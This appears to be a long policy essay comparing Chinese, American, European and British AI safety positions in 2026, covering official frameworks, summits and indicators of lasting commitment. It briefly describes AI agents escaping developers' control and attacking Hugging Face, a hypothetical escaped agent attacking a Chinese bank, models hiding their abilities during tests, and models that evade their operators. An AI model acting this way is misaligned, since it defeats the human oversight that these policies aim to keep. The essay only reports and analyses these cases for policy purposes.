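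The framework criticises closed models as well as open ones, because a closed model's developer alone sets its safeguards, under rules that outsiders can hardly check. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" among the inherent risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, but it doesn't name the United States. These controls are a trade dispute, so not every item in the framework is a frontier safety measure.

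In TC260's framework, Chinese technical officials also adopted the words on risk awareness from Xi's speech as a guiding principle and said they were looking for answers to the four questions he had raised about living with AI. The framework is only guidance, but its main readers include companies that build AI in China, so it is hard to argue that Xi's warning was meant only for the foreign guests in Shanghai.

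### Chen Yixin's ranking of risks

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, had published his essay on AI risks the day before, in a magazine run by the CAC. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called it one of the clearest accounts so far of how Beijing sees the dangers of AI. Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down, and Bloomberg found no sign that he had timed the essay to answer them.

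The minister put political security first. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists his other concerns as cybersecurity, espionage, data protection, technological development, social governance and military affairs. On cybersecurity, he warned that AI was making it faster and easier to find flaws in computer systems and write malicious software. On technology, he repeated Xi's complaint and accused countries with an advantage in AI of using national security as a reason to impose controls and monopolise standards.

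The main risks Amodei listed were loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. His list and the minister's overlap on cyberattacks. The minister thought the danger came mostly from hostile people and rival states that use AI, and Bloomberg concluded that he saw AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and strategic rivalry.

Chen Yixin's priorities also differ from those of TC260, which works under the regulator that published his essay. TC260's framework gives much more attention to AI systems that act against their users' wishes. Because Chen is a minister, his essay is a better guide to what the leadership is likely to protect first, while the framework is more useful for predicting what regulators may later ask of developers. Neither document supports the idea that one official Chinese view of AI safety replaced one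 official Western view.

### Xi's visit to Washington

Both sides set out terms before Xi met Trump in Washington in late September. Around the start of that month, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for talks on AI. The two main conditions, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, were that the talks must separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and that the United States must show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. The post attacked Anthropic by name and said Washington should investigate such companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its own models.

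The broadcaster also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. According to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress, the American side had the more modest aim of cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information.

The think tank argued that the United States had already met most of the second condition, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and Illinois would require independent audits. That assessment is generous, because the audits would not begin until 2028 and it was unclear whether the federal government, which would have to make any deal with China, was investigating anyone.

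Expectations were low. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", and that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said at a security conference in Beijing that the two governments should strengthen their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

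After the meeting, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The leaders had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so the channel was the more significant result. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message could explain what had happened and help the bank stop the agents.

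A channel like this is useful only after something has gone wrong and the laboratory has noticed. The Center for American Progress had recommended a similar channel, but also a shared definition of genuine security threats and regular talks about pacing. The two announced measures would not limit what either country's developers could build or how quickly.

### Did Beijing refuse restraint or the American terms?

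Much of the evidence suggests that Beijing objected to the terms of the proposed slowdown. Guo complained of confrontation, and a plan that kept China behind was easy to describe as confrontational. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the Global Times that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages", which a slowdown that preserved the American lead would do. Salib (2026) likewise argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing would never accept a deal that put it permanently in second place. The state broadcaster's conditions would also make little sense if Beijing had ruled out every restriction on its models.

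However, Chinese officials showed no sign of wanting a general slowdown, even a fair one. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. TC260 put innovation first immediately after warning about self-improving AI, and Chen Yixin proposed tighter control without slower development. Nobody in the Chinese government appears to have answered Amodei by proposing equal limits for both countries. If the government had objected only to unfair terms, it would have had good reason to suggest better ones, if only to embarrass Washington.

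The US government also never made Beijing an official offer. Amodei runs a company, and the US president rejected the idea. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He may have been right, but his government had not tested the claim by publicly proposing equal limits.

The evidence best fits the view that Beijing was unwilling to slow AI development in general but left room for limits on particular dangerous abilities if these applied equally to American companies. A joint rule against releasing models that can attack power grids without human help might have met the broadcaster's conditions. A cap on computing power would probably not have, because the country with more chips would have kept its advantage.

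Those who wanted a deal disagreed about how to get one. Salib thought Washington should be ready to threaten to slow China's progress to win an agreement binding both sides. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted the United States to pause first, partly to show China it was serious, and resume competing only if negotiations failed. Xi's complaint about overstretching national security suggests that a threat could confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety was a pretext for containment. A unilateral American pause would address that suspicion more directly, but it would require a president who believed the danger was real.

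## October to December 2026: where each government stands

After the September summit, Washington and Beijing had a channel for AI incidents and a promise of more talks, but no agreed rules. Over the next ten weeks, China's leaders told officials to build a warning system for AI risks, Trump said he could accept guardrails, and France and Britain each launched an international initiative. None of these steps placed a legal duty on frontier AI developers.

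### China's October guidance

On 9 October, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published joint guidance on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth based on advanced technology. Tao and Ma (2026) report in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces* that the guidance's main measure of success is total factor productivity, how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

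The full Chinese text, published by the state news agency Xinhua, has 19 points, and the tenth is about AI. The leaders want officials to carry out AI Plus in full, put AI into cars, phones, computers and humanoid robots, and push its use in every industry. In the last sentence of that point, they ask for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.

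Xi had asked the Politburo for the same things in April 2025. The request now carries more authority than it did in the AI Plus policy, which the State Council issued alone, but it is no more detailed. The leaders do not name loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks, so officials must decide what the warning system should look for.

The guidance also does not specify who must build the system or set a deadline. All regions and departments must implement the document as a whole. Two economic bodies, the office of the Party's economic policy commission and the NDRC (the planning agency that already runs AI Plus), coordinate the work and evaluate progress. The CAC, which reviews chatbots, has no assigned role. If China had no working system in 2028, it would be hard to say which official was responsible.

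The leaders threaten to punish officials who cause major losses by rushing into projects or investing blindly. That might stop a city from building a data centre nobody needs, but it gives the city no particular reason to ask whether the models running there are safe. In another point, the leaders make safety a condition for developing drones and commercial spaceflight. They attach no such condition to the spread of AI, although the general principles at the start ask officials to balance development and security.

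Ministries may still fill in the gaps. TC260 did so with its emergency-response guidelines after Xi's request in 2025, but the guidelines did not cover loss of control.

Chinese officials can be more specific about a risk when they choose to be. Two weeks after the October guidance, the State Council's General Office issued 18 tasks on AI and employment. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), they include a mechanism for assessing the risk to jobs when organisations adopt AI, early warnings of job losses, and more help for workers who need to change occupation. These tasks put some conditions on adoption, so Beijing's enthusiasm for AI has limits. The November article in the Party's theory journal discussed a threat to human survival, but no comparable list of tasks for addressing that threat accompanied it.

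### Trump on guardrails and regulation

On 4 October, three weeks after calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. His administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name does not limit the task force to systems more capable than people. The Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Trump had also turned to the intelligence agencies in June, when he assigned the NSA to decide which models the government should examine early. Staff at these agencies know a good deal about what foreign hackers do with AI, but the agencies do not regulate American companies.

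In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The two remarks are compatible if a guardrail is something weaker than a regulation, such as a voluntary test or an understanding with Beijing. Trump's June order, which is voluntary, fits that reading. But he has not defined "guardrail", and his government restricted two Anthropic models that same month without any published rule. His objection to regulation is therefore a better guide to the laws he might sign than to how far his officials might go in a particular case.

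His condition about China also makes American caution depend on estimates of the American lead, which ranged from four to eight months in CAISI's 2026 assessments. An agreement that also bound Chinese developers would largely remove this objection, which is one reason the next Trump–Xi meeting mattered.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

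The public accounts overlap on one general point, that both presidents wanted their countries to cooperate on AI. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which carries Xinhua's English report, Trump calls for closer cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's "security risks" and ensure that it "always remains under human control". For "security", the Chinese version on the CAC's website uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

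Xinhua attributed the sentence on human control to Xi alone. It reported that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and it did not mention military AI.

The more specific claims came from the American side:

- **Joint rules.** Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), notes that he spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.
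- **Military decisions.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the same day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, as AsiaOne reported. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

Voice of America reported that it had found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen wrote that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

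In September, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But in the Chinese account of the November meeting, Trump uses the new term and Xi still uses the old one. This is another reason for care, because Beijing may have seen less of a commitment in a polite conversation than Washington did. Still, Xi would have had little reason to object to the principle Bessent described, since he had called for human control himself.

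Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the first version, an air-defence system could not fire at an incoming missile on its own, while under the second it probably could. Both versions are broader than the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

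Either version would restrict what commanders may hand over to a machine, but would do little for frontier safety in the wider sense. Such an agreement would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because they were not acting on military orders.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". This is close to what China's state broadcaster demanded in September, that Washington separate real security threats from technological rivalry. His statement also suggests that military decisions were an easy subject because neither government had to slow any developer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in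 Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

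The Paris Call covers more of frontier safety than the February 2025 statement, which had about ten times as many signatory countries but no commitments on testing. The Call's weakness is the phrase "where appropriate", which could let a company decide that outside testing was inappropriate for a model it used only internally, even though OpenAI's July incident began with such models.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The absence of the two governments matters most for enforcement, because they have authority over nearly all the leading developers. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing thinks, because a small group of mostly like-minded governments may not have tried hard to include China, as with some of the agreements of 2023 and 2024.

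On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

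British ministers complained in 2025 that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance, and the compact is their first detailed alternative. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee asked for such a bill in September, and the government has been promising legislation since 2024. Waiting for the G20 makes British law depend on governments that have shown little interest in binding rules.

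### Loss of control, duties and dates

| | Loss of control | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's guidance, 9 October | Not named, though AI must be "controllable" | Officials must build a warning system; none for developers | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No common limit for this or any other risk | Voluntary promises on testing and incident alerts | None |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November | Asks for human control | None | None |
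| Bessent on Shenzhen, 20 November | Military decisions only | Human involvement, with no written text | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Human control, and AI that improves itself | None yet | Agreement sought during 2027 |

The Chinese guidance has one advantage over the others because officials must obey it as an order from their leaders. Signatories can ignore the Paris Call and suffer only some embarrassment. But the guidance names no responsible agency and sets no deadline, so officials can easily postpone acting on it. It also does not apply to the laboratories where a loss of control would probably begin.

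Burnham was the most direct about the danger, but his proposal is the furthest from taking effect. His date is a target for reaching an agreement, which governments would then have to carry out. The EU's law and code of practice already name loss of control, oblige developers to act and set dates that are in force.

### "Human control" in both camps

By December, Xi and Burnham were both calling for humans to keep control of AI, and Bessent was saying something similar about its military use. This makes it harder to argue that China and the West simply traded places. If they had, Western leaders should have stopped using the language of safety, but the British prime minister had just made it the centre of his AI diplomacy.

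Chinese diplomats were also using the phrase before the two sides supposedly traded places. Xi's wording in Shenzhen is almost identical to that of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published before the Bletchley summit in 2023. Britain, by contrast, returned to a theme it had played down in public.

The three men probably meant different things. Burnham was speaking of AI that develops without human direction, and Bessent of soldiers and weapons. Xi did not say which kind of control he meant. Bessent's word "involved" is the weakest of the three, because an officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every decision but may control very few of them.

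The two presidents still differ. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the contrast on the day they met, and it supports the weak form of the reversal claim, but only for Washington. Even for Washington, the contrast was less clear by the next day, when Trump presented joint safety rules as a success of his trip.

Shared wording may help Burnham in 2027, since the G20 works by consensus and Washington and Beijing could probably both accept a sentence on human control. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, given Chinese suspicion of joint testing and the White House's opposition to global governance of AI.

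## Why the positions moved, and what would show that the change lasts

By the end of 2026, leaders in Beijing, London and Washington were all talking about human control of AI, probably for different reasons. Those reasons affect how long the talk will last. A government that warns about AI to win friends abroad will stop once that no longer works, but one that fears its own laboratories' models has reason to continue whatever other governments do.

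### Why Chinese officials say more about risk

One explanation is that Chinese models improved. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, Xiaomeng Lu wrote that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers gave the safety of the underlying models low priority and thought regulating applications was enough. Lu links the firmer language of 2026 to Chinese models now being close to the frontier. If this is right, officials should grow more concerned with each stronger Chinese model, and the testing rules should eventually reflect that concern. Chinese developers are ambitious. For example, jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

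Better Chinese models may explain why Beijing's concern about AI safety grew, but something else must have started it. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had already moved up Beijing's list of priorities by August 2024, five months before DeepSeek's reasoning model showed how close Chinese developers had come to Western ones.

The Party's fear of disorder may also explain the shift. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that fears of AI displacing workers have risen sharply in two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party also worries about the public's anxiety, which is a political problem even if the jobs turn out to be safe. A leadership worried about disorder would write rules on forbidden content, fraud, companion chatbots and employment first, and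 on weapons tests last. This explanation fits the rules China has written so far better than any other. It is weaker at explaining why TC260 wrote about models that hide their abilities during tests, since that issue is unlikely to cause protests.

A less flattering explanation is that talking about safety improves China's standing abroad while Washington is absent. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* reports that more than a dozen participants in unofficial talks between Western and Chinese experts said China's image as the more responsible power had gained ground after Trump took office. If so, Chinese safety talk should fade when Washington returns, because China would no longer stand out.

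Washington did partly return to AI safety in 2026, and Chinese warnings grew stronger. Xi gave his first known warning about loss of control of AI two months after Trump agreed to a dialogue, and the Qiushi article on human survival appeared in the week the two presidents met in Shenzhen. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. But it was not a clean test, because Trump still opposed regulation, which left Beijing plenty of room to look responsible.

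The prediction may also be backwards. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden official recalls that Beijing at first gave American requests to discuss the subject "a cold shoulder", but changed its approach after realising that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead and that talking had little downside. In that case, Beijing gained standing by talking with Washington, not by filling a gap Washington had left. If a desire for standing can lead Beijing to talk more about safety whether or not the Americans take part, an increase in talk is not enough to show that standing is the motive.

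Scientists may also have persuaded officials. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University's security centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019. Xiao, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes that many experts on both sides have similar worries, and that unofficial dialogues have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biology. If such experts caused the shift, ideas should appear in their writing before they appear in official documents. Some have, since Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were warning about uncontrollable AI before TC260 did.

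The next idea to watch is pacing, or slowing down AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of the proposal but did not reject it. Some doubted the motives of the Americans calling for it, and others doubted that it could work, but in conversation some influential policy experts showed interest. Chinese officials made no statement about earlier American calls for a slowdown, in June and July, and reacted only when Amodei combined the idea with an attack on the Communist Party. If a call for pacing appears in an official Chinese document in the next two years, the case that the scientists have influence will be much stronger.

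China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength severely constrain what individual scientists and companies can do. Officials may listen to experts mainly when the advice suits them. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle between control and growth, which could also weaken official concern even if no one changes their mind about the danger.

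### Why Washington turned away and partly came back

The American retreat began on the day the White House changed party, but that change explains the date of the retreat better than it explains what came after. Support for regulating frontier models has not always followed party lines. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's first frontier bill, and by June 2026 Trump's officials were testing unreleased models and restricting two of them.

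Competition with China is the reason American politicians give most often. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report (Qi, 2026), says that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. If this explanation is right, American caution will shrink as the country's lead over China shrinks.

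However, American fears of losing an AI race to China began before the US retreat on AI safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Biden shared those fears and restricted China's access to chips, yet he also made developers report their safety tests. Competition with China therefore cannot alone explain why Trump dropped the safety rules.

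Transformer puts much of the blame on the technology industry, which helped spread the story of a race. The phone calls that led Trump to cancel the signing of his testing order in May 2026 fit this account well. But in September Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown, even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported one. That would be unexpected if the large AI companies decided federal policy. Nvidia's head sided with Trump, so anyone who favours this explanation has to say which companies matter.

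The partial return in 2026 has a clearer cause in the hacking abilities of Mythos. If the government was reacting to that shock, its policy should address cyberattacks and little else, and the June order set benchmarks only for cyberattacks. A different kind of shock should then widen the policy. In the July attack on Hugging Face, developers lost control of their own agents, but no federal duty had followed by December. One difference is that Mythos threatened the banks and Bessent took up the matter. A shock may change policy only if a powerful cabinet member takes it up.

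### Acts that cost something

A costly signal is an act that a government would avoid if it did not mean what it said. Suppose a government gains 2 points of goodwill from a speech about AI risk and loses nothing. Any government would give that speech, so we can't infer a government's beliefs from it. Now suppose a government loses 5 points by holding back a popular model and gains 2 points of goodwill. A government with no interest in safety would end up 3 points worse off, so only one that values the extra safety at more than 3 points would hold the model back.

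The reasoning fails if the act has some other benefit. If holding back the model also harms a rival, and the government values that harm at 4 points, it would gain overall even if it cared nothing for safety.

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) applies a similar argument to climate policy. If China cared only about energy security, it would have no reason to work so hard to replace its abundant coal or to cut emissions from steel and cement. Chan therefore believes that Chinese leaders are genuinely concerned about the climate, and dates the turning point to the late 2000s. He concludes that AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority in China rather than a foreign demand.

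#### A Chinese example

China could show that it is willing to make sacrifices for frontier safety by limiting its open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists their benefits as goodwill abroad, possible customers for Chinese cloud services, and attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff. They also put pressure on expensive American competitors. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, sees them as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A rule against publishing any model that could attack a power grid would put some of these benefits at risk.

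Beijing has taken a step that resembles such a rule. From June 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. By late October, China had introduced new AI export controls, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may later set different rules for different levels of risk.

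Export controls are ambiguous evidence of concern about safety, because they keep valuable know-how from competitors as well as dangerous tools from criminals. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS could not tell in July whether the talks reflected worry about misaligned models or about leaking technology. A limit that also stopped a dangerous model from being published inside China would be harder to explain as trade policy.

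#### A Western example

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which had a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) reported that in the previous week the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many models, were all from Chinese companies. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called the restriction "a great move for China".

The restriction shows that Washington would accept a loss to keep strong hacking tools from some users. But it also denied technology to China, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, so safety need not have been the only motive. The European Commission's motives are similarly hard to judge, because most of the leading developers it supervises are American and penalising them costs Europe's own industry little. An order against Mistral, the French developer, would be better evidence of how much Europe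 will give up for safety.

### Seven indicators

Outsiders can observe several signs of lasting change that are harder to fake than a speech. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but it would be hard to argue that a government meeting most of them was only talking.

1. Binding frontier duties. The measure is what the law obliges developers to do about weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The threshold is a duty, already in force, to assess and reduce all three.
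2. State power to delay a release. The measure is whether officials can stop or withdraw a model because of frontier risk. The threshold is a power set out in published law that applies to every leading developer.
3. Enforcement. The measure is the number of formal decisions about frontier risk. The threshold is one fine, binding order or refusal against a leading developer under published rules.
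4. Published company evaluations. The measure is the share of a country's new flagship models that have public results on frontier risks by the day of launch. The threshold is four in five over a year.
5. Money and staff. The measure is the budget and technical workforce of the public body that tests models. The threshold is 100 technical staff and funding for more than one year.
6. Limits on open-weight releases. The measure is what a developer must do before publishing a model's weights. The threshold is a compulsory test for dangerous abilities, with publication forbidden if the model fails.
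7. Survival. The measure is what happens to a policy after a change of leader, governing party or summit host. The threshold is that it keeps its powers and funding for at least a year afterwards.

The explanations for China's behaviour imply different actions. If China is worried about advanced models, we should expect duties on frontier developers, more testing staff and limits on open weights. If it fears disorder, it could write many new rules without doing any of these things. If it wants standing abroad, it would issue declarations and set up organisations.

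### Research, staff and money

The most encouraging Chinese figures are for research. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The rise is nearly 60 per cent, though comparing two single months may exaggerate or hide the trend. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

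A broader count still puts the United States well ahead. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits each article to every country where one of its authors works.

| | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth over the period | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
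| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |

China's total is about 94 articles a month, more than Concordia AI found in April 2026, so this count must use a much wider definition of safety. It also leaves out work published only in Chinese. The growth rates show that Chinese researchers were catching up before Trump returned to office, which is another reason to doubt that American absence started the change. Tsinghua University published 588 articles, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646.

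Influence is less evenly spread than output. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that, of the most-cited tenth of safety articles from each year, 44 per cent had American authors, 18 per cent had Chinese authors and 17 per cent had European authors. Chinese authors were also less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole.

Publishing more safety papers does not necessarily make models safer. In May 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring project reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An earlier Concordia AI survey found Chinese researchers paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, but doing less work on interpreting frontier models.

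Companies employ few people to apply this research. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, roughly estimate that each main Chinese developer has only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They have an interest in a low figure because they are raising money for a project to help these companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, created an alignment and preparedness team in October 2026 and began recruiting 10 researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) calls ByteDance's AI unit the first frontier laboratory in China to set up such a department. If the staffing estimate is about right, the 10 recruits would be a large addition by Chinese standards.

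Nobody seems to know how much money China spends on frontier safety. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent researchers had "basically no money". Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the figures do not list AI safety separately. Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap, because a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and its bank account. Researchers therefore depend mostly on universities, state laboratories and companies, and their funding could disappear if official priorities changed.

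Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, not as a research priority of their own. Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving less computing power for tests. That may be true, but the argument also serves companies that want more chips. If laboratories mostly do what the rules require, a binding duty to test for frontier risk would probably change their behaviour more than another voluntary pledge.

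### Readings in December 2026

| Indicator | China | US federal government | US states | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding frontier duties | Not met: duties mainly concern content | Not met: reporting duty ended in January 2025 | Partly: California requires disclosure and a safety framework | Met | Not met: promised bill has not appeared |
| Power to delay a release | Partly: the CAC can refuse a filing, mainly over content | Partly: officials have restricted models without published rules | Not met | Met: since August 2026 | Not met |
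| Enforcement | Not met | Partly: restrictions on two Anthropic models | Partly: California's suit against OpenAI is pending | Not met: requests and warnings so far | Not met |
| Published evaluations | Not met: 9 of 857 models had results by launch | Unclear: leading developers publish, but there is no matching count | Partly: California requires a public report at release | Partly: reports go to the regulator | Unclear: no legal duty |
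| Money and staff | Not met: no staffed national institute | Not met: CAISI has about $10 million | Not met | Not met: 36 people in the evaluation unit | Met: over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year |
| Limits on open weights | Not met: export controls only | Not met: the choice is the developer's | Not met | Partly: frontier duties also cover open models | Not met |
| Survival | Untested: same leader throughout | Partly: testing survived, the reporting duty did not | Untested: California changes governor in January 2027 | Partly: frontier duties survived the Digital Omnibus | Met: the institute survived the 2024 change of government |

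Chinese companies publish very few safety evaluations. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 models. The companies may have tested some of these models privately.

Some observers would give China more credit for its power to delay a release. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, describes China's testing requirements for consumer products as stronger than any American requirement. This is a fair statement about legal power, but the indicator concerns frontier risk.

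The summit series fails the survival indicator because the work on risk thresholds that ministers began in Seoul did not outlast the move to Paris. Britain's institute fared much better through a change of governing party, probably because it had staff and a budget, while the summit work depended entirely on the next host's willingness to continue it.

### AI safety in parallel

Most of these readings can improve without a treaty. In July 2026, Sheehan, at Carnegie, proposed a policy based on this point, which he called "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements between the United States and China are probably out of reach for now. Each country would instead keep developing AI and reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the most important decisions would be domestic.

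The two governments would still talk, partly to make systems in both countries safer. They would share warnings about new threats and ways to test whether a model can, for example, discover a new pathogen or deliberately evade its operator. They would also talk so that each side can see what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to move faster, and feel pressure to do the same.

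Sharing tests carries its own risk, because learning how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Washington should want even an adversary to use it. These figures are illustrative, and officials would struggle to agree on real ones, but the comparison would rule out exchanges that mostly increased capability.

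He also thinks each side can learn from the other. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese regulators know how to register models, test them and update technical standards without greatly slowing the industry. He would not copy China's controls on speech.

Sheehan's plan does not require trust. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a danger, the Americans could ask detailed questions, and the answers would soon show whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about the problem. Sheehan would also keep chip controls out of the talks, because a country that improved safety only in exchange for chips would do it half-heartedly.

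Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected Beijing not to negotiate on safety in good faith, and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The parallel approach partly avoids this objection because it does not depend on China keeping a bargain, but a Chinese delegation could still come to collect information and offer little. The parallel approach also differs from McGuire's on the use of chip controls, which McGuire sees as a way to change Beijing's calculations.

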